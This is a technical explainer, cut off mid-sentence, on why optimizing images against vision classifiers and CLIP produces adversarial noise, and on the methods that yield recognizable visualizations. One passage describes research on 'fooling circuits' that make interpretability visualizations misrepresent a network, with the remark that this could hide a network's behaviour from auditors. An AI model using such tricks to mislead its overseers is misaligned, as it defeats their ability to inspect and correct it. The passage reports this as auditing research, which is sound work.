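The models' accuracies on photographs differ by less than 6 percentage points, but the share of images that the second classifier got right ranges from 16 to 80 percent. A model's accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to what a search against it will produce. None of the images looked realistic, even those from the best version.

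### Checkerboards from strides and pooling

Some of the fine texture comes from the network's design. A convolutional network shrinks the image as it processes it, often with a *strided convolution*, which moves a small grid of weights across the image two pixels at a time. As a result, different pixels are multiplied by different weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16×16 image and a 2×2 grid that contains three weights of 1 and one of −1. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels in every 2×2 block and −1 at the fourth, which makes a regular pattern across the image.

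The coverage can also be uneven. With a 3×3 grid and a stride of 2, some pixels contribute to one output, some to two and some to four. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNets also contain 1×1 grids with a stride of 2, where only a quarter of the inputs receive any gradient. *Max-pooling* has a similar effect because it keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the whole gradient goes to one position and the others get zero.

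*Feature Visualization* names strides and pooling as an important part of the cause, but says its authors do not fully understand the patterns. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by measuring the share of the gradient's strength that lies at high frequencies in each layer of a ResNet-50. That share jumped at every max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so the jumps do not depend on anything the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over each block, clearly reduced the high frequencies.

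This is good evidence that architecture adds fine texture to the gradient. But evolutionary search and random pixel changes also find unrecognizable images with high scores without computing a gradient, so checkerboards in the gradient cannot explain why those images score well.

Vision transformers provide another test. They cut the image into square patches, often 16 or 32 pixels wide, and pass every patch through the same weights. The patches do not overlap or leave gaps, so each pixel is used exactly once, and the standard design has no max-pooling. If strides and pooling were the whole cause, searches against transformers should give much cleaner pictures.

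The search also finds patterns instead of objects when the model is a transformer. Fort and Whitaker got adversarial patterns when they optimized raw pixels against CLIP models with transformer image encoders. Gupta and colleagues found that a transformer was the easiest of their three classifiers to fool with static. Muzellec and colleagues report that their results for a transformer agree with those for ResNet-50.

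Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that the result depends on which part of a transformer the search targets. When they maximized entries of the queries, keys and values, the vectors through which patches exchange information, fine, adversarial patterns dominated despite a smoothness penalty and several augmentations. The same method produced recognizable textures and objects for units in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. Those layers use 3,072 numbers per patch, compared with 768 in each query, key or value vector. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the smaller vectors pack several concepts into each number, but they did not test this directly.

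They also found that transformers rely much less than convolutional networks on the high frequencies in photographs. Together with the static results, this suggests that a model can classify photographs without fine detail and still give high scores to fine patterns made by a search.

### Many images, one encoding

CLIP's image encoder turns an image of 150,528 numbers into an encoding of 512, so near any image there are at least 150,016 independent directions in which a tiny change barely affects the encoding. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that share an encoding as a large set containing both recognizable pictures and noise-like ones. A search based only on the encoding does not favor the recognizable ones, which are a tiny minority of all possible images.

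Optimizing raw pixels gives noise, but Fort and Whitaker get recognizable images from the same kind of models by optimizing layers at many resolutions together, with small shifts and added noise. So good solutions exist, and how the search moves through the space of images affects whether it finds them. They say they lack a complete theory of why their method works.

Counting dimensions shows that noise can match a photograph's score, but it doesn't explain why many fooling images score well above any photograph. It also doesn't explain why the patterns are so often fine-grained, since an encoder could just as well ignore coarse differences.

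Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the variation is coarse. Power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so a wave with 100 cycles across the image has about 1/10,000 the power of a wave with one cycle. This can make a scorer sensitive to fine patterns.

First, a small difference between classes can be very informative if images otherwise vary little in that direction. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose images follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which records how much images vary in each direction. The best possible classifier scores an image x by xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient is Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ in effect divides the class difference in each direction by the variance there.

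Suppose a coarse pattern has a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1, while a fine pattern has a mean of ±0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Both are equally good evidence of the class, but even a perfect classifier for these data would weight each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1/1² = 1 for the coarse pattern and 0.01/0.01² = 100 for the fine one. Gradient ascent will therefore change the fine pattern 100 times as fast as the coarse one, which moves the search towards fine texture.

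Second, training may barely change how a scorer responds to patterns that are nearly absent from photographs. When gradient descent trains a linear scorer, each update adds or subtracts multiples of the training images. If those images have almost no power at some frequency, the weights there stay close to their random starting values. The same is true of the first layer of a deep network. These nearly unchanged weights have almost no effect on the scores of ordinary photographs, but a search can add the matching pattern to an image at full strength.

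The two routes lead to different predictions about whether images that fool one model will fool others. Informative patterns belong to the data, so other models should learn them too. Leftover weights depend on each network's random start, so images that exploit them should fail on other models. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from their fixed-rule training set were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from another network, which is consistent with the first prediction. The sparse dots that fooled one OpenCLIP model rarely fooled its close relative. This fits the second prediction better, but the difference in patch size could also explain the failure.

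## How do DeepDream and feature visualization get recognizable images?

DeepDream and feature visualization use gradient ascent on the image, the same search that produces adversarial patterns. They get recognizable pictures by starting from a photograph, penalizing or excluding unnatural images, or slowing down changes to fine detail.

### DeepDream step by step

Google's 2015 notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, starts from an ordinary photograph, such as a cloudy sky. It runs GoogLeNet up to a middle layer and maximizes the sum of the squared activations there. The derivative of ½a² is a, so each unit affects the gradient in proportion to how strongly it already responds. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. If a cloud looks a little like a bird, the first step makes it more birdlike, which makes the bird-related units respond more strongly, and the next step pushes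 the cloud further in the same direction.

The full procedure is:

1. Shrink the photograph by a factor of 1.4 three times, which gives four sizes. For a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, the smallest copy is about 373 pixels wide.
2. Take the smallest copy and shift it by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction. Pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge.
3. Compute the gradient, divide it by its mean absolute value, multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the image. This changes the pixel values by 1.5 levels on average, on the scale from 0 to 255.
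4. Undo the shift and clip any values outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the copy has had ten updates.
6. Subtract the original small copy, so that only the added detail remains. Enlarge this detail, add it to the next larger copy of the photograph, and continue from step 2 until the full-size image is done.

The division in step 3 keeps the step size similar across layers and images, but it is not a prior because it does not favour natural images. Three other parts of the method do act as priors. The starting photograph provides a natural layout, which 40 small updates are too few to erase. The random shifts work against patterns that need an exact alignment. Working from coarse to fine makes some of the added shapes large, since a shape 50 pixels wide in the smallest copy ends up about 137 pixels wide.

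The notebook also feeds its output back in as input 100 times, zooming in by 5 percent each time. The photograph's influence fades until random noise would have worked equally well as the starting point.

The animals in DeepDream pictures come from the training data. Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that their network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, and about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. When they started from noise and used a network trained on photographs of places, they got architectural patterns instead. The many eyes probably have the same origin. Almost all animal classes have eyes, and the objective adds up activations over all positions, so each extra eye can raise the score. The images also depend on the layer chosen, with lower layers giving strokes and simple ornaments and higher ones giving whole objects.

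To draw a class such as "banana" from random noise, Mordvintsev and colleagues needed an explicit prior that makes neighbouring pixels similar. Mordvintsev's later notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (2016), compares ways of getting smooth images when optimizing for a single channel. Optimizing at several scales improved on plain gradient ascent, but the images still contained mostly fine detail. Blurring the image at every step would suppress that detail but would need more steps. The notebook instead splits the gradient into bands from coarse to fine and rescales each band to the same strength, which gave a smooth image with only ten steps per scale.

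### From smoothness penalties to real photographs

*Feature Visualization* arranges the remedies by how strongly they restrict the image. Frequency penalties are at the weak end and act directly on fine detail. One of them, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. A blur multiplies the wave at frequency f by a factor h(f) that is smaller for finer waves. A gradient step of size 1 on the penalty ½(1 − h(f))|z|², where z is the strength of that wave, multiplies z by the same factor, so blurring acts as a penalty that grows with the wave's frequency.

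These penalties suppress static and fine stripes, but they also suppress real edges, which contain high frequencies. A bilateral filter blurs edges less because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour.

The next remedy is augmentation. The search then maximizes

average over random transformations τ of s(τ(x)).

A linear scorer whose weights contain vertical stripes shows why this suppresses fragile patterns. Adding the same stripes to an image raises the score by some amount A when the two sets line up. If the image shifts sideways by d pixels, the added stripes contribute A·cos(2πd/p), where p is the distance between stripes. When d is p/2, they lower the score by A. Averaged over all whole-pixel shifts from −16 to 16, the contribution is only 3 percent of A for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, but 96 percent for stripes that repeat every 200 pixels.

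The search can draw one random transformation per step instead of computing this average each time. Over many steps, the changes that help only at one alignment largely cancel, and so do the checkerboards that come from strides. In the earlier example, a 2×2 grid with a stride of 2 gave three pixels in every block a gradient of 1 and the fourth a gradient of −1. Random shifts put every pixel in each of the four positions about equally often, so its average gradient is about 0.5 and the checkerboard disappears.

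This argument applies only to patterns that need a particular alignment. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so a repeated texture may raise the score wherever it falls, and random shifts do little to suppress it.

Transformations also reduce the score that the search can reach. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured this on a vision transformer, using the Fourier method described below. The images reached an average logit of 3.2 with transformations and 12.4 without them. But removing the transformations also made the images less similar to real photographs. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features, rose from 259 to 312.5. Transformations are also central to making pictures with CLIP.

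Learned priors are stronger. *Feature Visualization* cites two papers from 2016 by Anh Nguyen and coauthors as examples. One searches the latent code z of a generator g, maximizing s(g(z)). The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The other uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore corrupted images, which gives an approximate gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is how probable x is as a natural image. The search can then climb both terms of

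log p(x) + log P(c|x) = log p(x|c) + log p(c).

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so this search looks for a probable image of class c. With such a prior, it is reasonable again to maximize a class probability instead of a logit, because images that merely suppress the other classes are improbable.

Learned priors exclude most noise, but they make it harder to tell which features of an image come from the classifier. If a generated dumbbell has an arm attached, the arm may come from the classifier or from the photographs that trained the generator.

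The strongest constraint is to search a dataset for the photographs that score highest instead of generating images. This excludes adversarial patterns, unless the dataset contains some. It can also show different kinds of image that activate a unit, and images that activate it only moderately. But photographs contain many things that merely occur together. If a unit's top photographs all show dog faces, they also all show dog eyes, and either could be the cause. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimization can separate the two because it adds only what raises the activation.

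A single optimized image can also mislead by showing only one of the things a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimizes several images together and penalizes them for being similar. For one unit, the single image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Images from the dataset supported this, and even included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single picture could describe it. However, the penalty can add unrelated content, including eyes.

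### The Fourier parameterization

The remedies above change the objective or the set of allowed images. The Fourier parameterization in *Feature Visualization* reduces fine patterns by changing the direction of each optimization step instead.

Suppose the search changes numbers z, and the image is x = Az for some fixed invertible matrix A. The gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇s, where ∇s is the gradient with respect to the pixels. A small gradient step on z therefore changes the image by

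ηAAᵀ∇s.

Because A is invertible, this change is zero exactly when ∇s is zero. The score still peaks at the same images, but the search takes a different path and may end at a different peak.

In this method, z contains the strengths of the waves that make up the image, and A multiplies each wave by a factor that falls with its frequency f. If this factor is 1/f, the step changes each wave by 1/f² times its ordinary gradient. For the same gradient, a wave with 100 cycles across the image then changes 10,000 times less than a wave with one cycle.

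This scaling matches photographs, whose power also falls roughly as 1/f². The earlier example with two normally distributed classes shows why it helps. The best classifier there had the gradient Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance of the images and μ points from one class average to the other. If we choose A so that AAᵀ = Σ, the step becomes ΣΣ⁻¹μ = μ, so the search moves along the actual difference between the classes. In the example with one coarse and one fine pattern, ordinary gradient ascent changed the fine pattern 100 times as fast as the coarse one. The rescaled search changes the fine pattern one hundredth as fast as the coarse one, which matches the real difference between the classes. A deep network is more complicated than this classifier, but its gradient can overemphasize fine patterns for the same reason.

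Colours need a similar correction because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and uses them to define three uncorrelated colour coordinates.

The published recipe combines this parameterization with the random shifts, rescaling and rotation described earlier, and runs the Adam optimizer for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam divides each number's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the strengths of coarse and fine waves change at similar rates in z. The factor 1/f applies only once, when A turns z into an image. The steps differ from the formula above, but fine detail still changes more slowly than coarse detail.

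*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether ordinary gradient ascent would reach the same images if it ran long enough. The score was still rising slowly after exponentially more steps, so the ordinary search may not have finished. But the new parameterization seemed to reduce fine patterns even with all other remedies turned off, which suggests that it leads the search to different peaks.

### Methods for newer networks

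The Fourier recipe was developed on GoogLeNet and works poorly on many later networks. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more power at high frequencies than photographs. They did not see this excess with older networks such as VGG.

Their own method, MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization), makes the frequency content a fixed constraint. A Fourier transform gives each wave a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. MACO keeps the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimizes only the phases φ:

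x = F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)),

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The search can move waves around but can't make any of them stronger. Unlike the Fourier parameterization, this excludes most images, including some of the peaks. Fel and colleagues chose to fix the magnitudes because people recognize objects mainly from phase. They use only two augmentations, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average, and run 256 steps.

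Classifiers often recognize MACO images made with a different classifier. Fel and colleagues tested 500 images from each of three networks on six held-out classifiers. For images made with a ResNet, the held-out classifiers' predictions matched the intended class in 82 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 20 to 64 percent for the Fourier method. For images made with a vision transformer, the ranges were 48 to 84 percent and 25 to 62 percent. FID improved much less, from 258 to 242 for the transformer, so the images were still far from photographs.

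*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of reference photographs instead of maximizing an activation. It records how strongly each channel responds at every position in the photographs, which can be training images of the target class, then changes the new image until its activations have a similar distribution. To compare the distributions, it sorts both sets of values and matches them by rank. If a channel's activations in the new image are 3, 1 and 7, and the sorted reference values are 0, 2 and 5, the targets become 2, 0 and 5. Features can therefore appear in new places, but filling the image with copies of one feature moves the distribution away from the reference. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit, so that grass behind an animal doesn't appear just because it was in the photographs.

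Görgün and colleagues classified each image with CLIP, which was not used to optimize the images. The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP's top prediction was correct.

| Network behind the images | Photographs | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
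| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

In a study with 58 people, participants also described VITAL's class images more accurately than those of the other methods when they did not know the class.

MACO does much worse in the tests by Görgün and colleagues than in those by Fel and colleagues. Even the ResNet50 used to produce the images gave the intended label to only 29.4 percent of them. Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at a resolution of 224 pixels, whereas Fel and colleagues made images of 512 pixels and cropped them. They also used different networks, so the settings may explain part of the gap.

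VITAL has an advantage partly because it uses reference photographs of the right class. Two networks that respond to different parts of a dog could both yield a recognizable dog, because the reference photographs show whole dogs. This makes VITAL more like a dataset search than its use of optimization suggests.

The newest method with human ratings uses a diffusion model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a search for the highest score finds images that are extreme and therefore unrepresentative. They sample instead from

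q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images and s(x) is the activation of the feature. Of all distributions with the same average activation, q stays closest to p, as measured by the KL divergence. At β = 0 it gives ordinary images, and as β grows it favours higher activations more strongly. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, has the diffusion model estimate the finished image at every step, computes the activation on that estimate, and adds its gradient to the half-finished image.

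One test compared EnergyDPS with two other methods, MACO and a search over text prompts. It used 100 randomly chosen features inside DINOv3 and adjusted each method to reach a similar activation. Four people saw four images per feature, without knowing which method made them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, the text prompt search 1.95, and MACO 1.92. The test did not include VITAL.

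The study was small, with only four raters, and it measured whether the images had a clear common theme. A strong prior can produce clear themes even if they match the feature poorly. Matching the activations reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because an image can contain the cause of the activation along with much else. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that influence the model. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends feature visualization to features inside diffusion models themselves.

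### Does a recognizable picture show what a unit responds to?

Sometimes the pictures reveal something about the network. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells, each one included a muscular arm, probably because the network had rarely or never seen a dumbbell without one. But a plausible picture alone is weak evidence of what a unit responds to. A better test is whether the picture helps people predict the unit's response to new images.

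Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on GoogLeNet. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activate a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 percent of the time with images made by the method in *Feature Visualization* (guessing would give 50 percent). With real photographs they were right 92 percent of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. When they saw just one strongly activating example, they were right 65 percent of the time with synthetic images and 73 percent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

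The synthetic images were therefore informative, but less so than photographs. The task somewhat favours photographs, because participants could match them to the new photographs by overall appearance. Borowski and colleagues used natural test images because people usually want to know how a network will handle natural inputs.

This comparison may miss the main advantage claimed for synthetic images, which is that they separate causes from things that merely occur together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activates a channel, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering a different part. Participants had to say which version activated the channel more. People who saw no examples were right 60 percent of the time, and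 people who saw synthetic examples 67 percent. Photographs, partly blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images all gave 66 to 67 percent, so synthetic images had no detectable advantage over the other kinds of example.

Better images may change this. Fel and colleagues repeated the occlusion task with 174 people and the class outputs of three networks. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than people who saw Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who saw neither kind. The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict. The study had no group that saw photographs, the simplest alternative, so it doesn't show whether MACO images work better than photographs.

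These experiments concern what people learn from the pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ask whether the pictures reflect the network's behaviour in the first place. They first built networks in which they do not. Their *fooling circuit* gives a unit one response to photographs and another to visualizations. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers, D a unit that responds to donuts, and E a small added classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for visualizations. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

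B = max(0, D − kE),
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)),
A = B + C.

When the input is a photograph, unit B outputs zero and unit A responds to feathers. During a visualization, unit C outputs zero and unit A responds to donuts. The search starts from noise, so unit E classifies the image as synthetic from the first step, and the search draws a donut. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits in GoogLeNet to swap the visualizations of all the class outputs, or to replace them with a picture of the Mona Lisa. GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

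A second method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything seen in photographs. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Someone could use these tricks to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor. Ordinary networks, which have no deliberate fooling circuits, may also process visualizations differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified GoogLeNet by comparing the activations that class visualizations and photographs caused in every layer. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between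 a visualization and photographs of its own class was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third.

So a "cat" visualization activates the cat output even though its activations in most of the earlier layers don't much resemble those of a cat image. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, because a drawing can show a cat with unusual colours and textures, but the mismatch extends to layers that respond to complex patterns and parts of objects.

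Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the highest- and lowest-scoring images cannot, in general, be enough to predict other scores. Consider two scorers for an image with only two pixels:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Two scorers can both have their lowest score, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest, 1, at (1, 1), so a perfect visualization method would give the same pictures for both. But at (1, 0) the first scorer gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Someone who saw only the pictures couldn't tell whether the score at (1, 0) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proofs extend this to neural networks, convex functions and several other classes. Predicting the score from the pictures is guaranteed to work only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input, or partly for functions known to change slowly.

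The theorem is about guarantees, and visualizations can be informative without them. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, people used synthetic images to predict activations with accuracy well above chance, because trained units are not arbitrary functions and people know a lot about photographs. Geirhos and colleagues themselves consider feature visualization useful for forming hypotheses, but recommend confirming them with other evidence. They advise combining it with dataset examples, although these can be manipulated too.

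*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to the comparison between visualizations and photographs. It starts from a photograph and raises the target activation, while a penalty keeps the activations at an earlier layer close to those of the original. It applies the same random crops and noise to the original and the altered image before comparing them. On the test from Geirhos and colleagues, ordinary visualizations again differed from photographs, but the accentuated images followed the typical activations of their class even more closely than real photographs did. Without the penalty, they were closer to ordinary visualizations.

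This shows that gradient ascent doesn't have to produce unnatural activations. However, the method starts with natural activations and penalizes departures from them, which partly guarantees a good result on this test. Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing the test also doesn't prove that an image explains the unit. In one example, *Feature Accentuation* took a photograph of an iguana and raised the classes that the photograph suppressed most, including "school bus". Features of a bus appeared in the picture, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original.

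## How can CLIP be made to produce pictures?

CLIP only scores images, but a search can change an image until CLIP scores it highly for a caption such as "a photo of a cat". Plain gradient ascent on the pixels gives noise, as it does with classifiers. Since 2021, researchers and artists have produced recognizable pictures by averaging the score over altered copies of the image and searching over something other than raw pixels.

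### Higher scores for an almost unchanged image

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, describe two ways the search goes wrong. To illustrate the first, they used the fast gradient sign method to raise a photograph's CLIP score for a text. The altered photograph looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher.

In the second, they searched the latent code of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. They started from a code that produces a dog and maximized the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture stayed a dog with slightly different colours. So even a strong prior like a generator does not exclude adversarial examples. This failure is harder to notice than noise because the picture still looks like a normal dog.

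To fix this, they maximize AugCLIP, the average CLIP score over randomly augmented copies of the image, which are shifted, resized, recoloured or partly blanked out. Maximizing AugCLIP soon turned the dog into a white cat. It also raised the plain CLIP score by about as much as maximizing that score directly, whereas maximizing the plain score did not raise AugCLIP in the same way. An image of a real cat could therefore reach a similar plain score, but the search using only that score had stopped at an altered dog.

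FuseDream also changes how the search starts. It draws 10,000 random latent codes, keeps up to 15 with the highest AugCLIP scores, and searches over a weighted sum of them, adjusting both the codes and the weights. Changing one weight moves the image a long way at once, which helps the search escape a poor local peak. The search is still limited to images BigGAN can produce.

Liu, Gong and colleagues tested the method by generating images for 30,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. A scorer then picked a caption for each image from 100 options. The table shows the percentage of correct picks, first with CLIP as the scorer and then with a separate retrieval model. It also shows the FID, which is lower when images resemble real photographs.

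| Images | CLIP | Separate model | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 82.8 | 68.6 | 6.1 |
| Big Sleep | 91.9 | 28.8 | 66.5 |
| FuseDream | 98.5 | 66.1 | 21.9 |
| DM-GAN | 65.5 | 91.9 | 27.3 |

Big Sleep, an earlier program, also searches BigGAN's latent code with CLIP. Its images and FuseDream's both score higher than real photographs on CLIP. Neither method optimizes against the separate model, which gives the right caption for only 28.8 percent of Big Sleep's images. FuseDream's images do almost as well as photographs on that model, so a much larger share of their gain is real. DM-GAN, a generator whose training rewarded high scores from the separate model, beats photographs on that model but falls well below them on CLIP.

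The table does not isolate the effect of averaging, since FuseDream differs from Big Sleep in its starting codes as well as its objective.

### Brush strokes and latent codes

The methods of 2021 and 2022 differ mainly in what the search can change. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) uses brush strokes. A drawing is a fixed number of strokes, usually 256, on a white background. Each stroke is a smooth curve with three to five control points, a thickness, a colour and a transparency. A differentiable renderer turns the strokes into pixels, so the search can use gradients to adjust every stroke. The search takes about 250 steps and averages the score over eight copies of the drawing, each randomly cropped and changed in perspective.

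Strokes act as a prior because they favour outlines and shapes over fine texture. Using fewer strokes makes this prior stronger. With 16 strokes, "The Eiffel Tower" comes out as a few straight lines, while drawings with many more strokes have shading, depth and a background.

Frans and colleagues compared four versions of the search on the same captions:

- **Strokes with augmentation** gave recognizable drawings.
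- **Strokes without augmentation** gave high-scoring drawings that made no sense to people.
- **Pixels with augmentation** gave interesting textures, but the colours and shapes did not form coherent objects.
- **BigGAN's latent code** gave detailed images, but failed on captions unlike anything the generator could produce.

This suggests that neither strokes nor augmentation is enough alone, although the evidence is a set of example pictures.

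BigGAN's limits also show in the images produced for captions with two objects. For "a dog near a boat", FuseDream produced a boat with a dog-like sail. An extended version of FuseDream generates two images, pastes one into the other and optimizes both together, penalizing visible mismatches between them.

VQGAN-CLIP, the method of Crowson and colleagues, uses a more flexible generator. VQGAN's latent code is a grid of vectors, each matched to an entry in a learned codebook, and a decoder turns the grid into an image. The search starts from random values and takes 400 steps. Because the grid allows many combinations that do not form a coherent scene, the images tended to be unstructured. Augmentation helped, but patches of unwanted texture often remained. Crowson and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large latent values:

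loss = CLIP loss + α · (1/N) Σ zᵢ²,

where the zᵢ are the N numbers in the latent code and α sets the strength of the penalty, which decreases during the search.

Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well images matched 12 captions. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, against 3.3 and 2.3 for two versions of GLIDE, OpenAI's diffusion model, and 2.7 for minDALL-E, an open imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E. The other models had one advantage, since they could submit the best of five images and VQGAN-CLIP had only one attempt. However, the comparison used small public versions of those models, and raters were told to value a match with the caption above image quality. The researchers also chose the captions themselves.

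The search was slow, taking about three minutes per image on a V100 graphics card, compared with 10 seconds for GLIDE and 16 for minDALL-E. But it needed no training and ran on free online hardware, and by 2022 people had used it more than 10 million times through commercial websites.

### Why augment the image?

VQGAN-CLIP takes many random crops of the image, then applies horizontal flips, affine changes (such as rotation, scaling and shearing), perspective and colour changes, and Gaussian noise. Crowson and colleagues say they do this because the gradient from a single image is noisy, and averaging over many copies reduces its variance. Frans and colleagues give a different reason: a search without augmentation often produces adversarial images.

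In FuseDream's second example, a search without augmentation raised the score easily, but the picture was still a dog. This suggests that noisy gradients are not the whole problem. If they were, the score should have been hard to raise without augmentation, and smaller steps should help.

*Referee Can Play* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar search over the latent code of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, with the vision-language model BLIP-2 as the scorer. One of the objectives was BLIP-2's matching loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the image and caption being a match. Without augmentation, the search reduced this loss to 0.002, which corresponds to a 99.8 percent probability of a match. On slightly altered copies of the same images, the average loss was 5.65, which corresponds to about 0.4 percent.

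With 30 altered copies per step, the average loss over such copies was 0.002. The loss on the unaltered image was also lower than before, at 0.00001, so augmentation seems to help the optimization too. Liu, Hu and colleagues prove that averaging over added Gaussian noise smooths the objective, which fits this result.

The two explanations overlap. Computing the gradient twice for the same unaltered image gives the same answer, so the "noise" must be the part of the gradient that changes when the image moves or changes colour slightly. Following that same part for hundreds of steps builds up fragile adversarial patterns.

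An augmentation is useful only if the caption remains true of the altered image. Liu, Hu and colleagues dropped horizontal flips and random crops because they made the images noticeably worse. A flip makes "a cup to the left of a plate" false, and a crop can remove the cup. Crowson and colleagues noted the risk with crops but found no problem in practice. The difference may come from the captions, because *Referee Can Play* concentrates on scenes with several objects and specific attributes, where a crop is more likely to remove something the caption mentions.

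The choice of augmentations also affects the picture. In example images from VQGAN-CLIP, affine transformations reduced clutter and repeated objects, perspective changes made three-dimensional shapes more consistent, and noise separated the foreground more clearly from the background.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Optimizing pixels directly, without a generator or strokes, can also produce recognizable images. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) started from a 64×64 image and enlarged it to 128×128 after 900 steps and to 224×224 after 1,800. The small image cannot contain very fine patterns, so the search has to determine the coarse layout first. The method also used augmentation and penalized large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. The results included a recognizable "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals".

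Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS), the method of Fort and Whitaker, works on all resolutions at once. It writes the image as

x = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ resize(Pᵣ) ), with the sum over r = 1, 2, …, 224,

where Pᵣ is a colour image of r×r pixels and "resize" enlarges it to full size. P₁ sets one colour for the whole picture, while P₂₂₄ can change every pixel separately. The full procedure is:

1. Build the image from its layers on a canvas of 336×336 pixels.
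2. Make 32 copies. For each one, cut out a window of 224×224 pixels, shifted at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction from the centre. The larger canvas means that no copy needs padding at the edges.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every copy. On a scale from 0 to 255, this is about 51 levels, so the noise is easy to see.
4. Compute each copy's similarity to the caption with three CLIP models, and average the gradients.
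5. Use the result to update all the layers together.
6. Repeat for 100 steps and keep the central 224×224 pixels.

The three models are OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and two OpenCLIP models with the same design but different training data. Fort and Whitaker say the second and third models improve the pictures only slightly.

A short calculation suggests why the layers help. As with the Fourier parameterization, they change how fast the search moves in different directions. If a layer of r×r pixels is enlarged to 224×224, each of its numbers controls about (224/r)² pixels and collects the gradient from all of them. For the same gradient per pixel, a smooth pattern in that layer therefore changes (224/r)² times as fast as it would in raw pixels. A wave with f cycles across the image also needs at least 2f pixels in each direction, so only layers with r ≥ 2f can represent it. Adding up these layers gives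 a total speed of roughly

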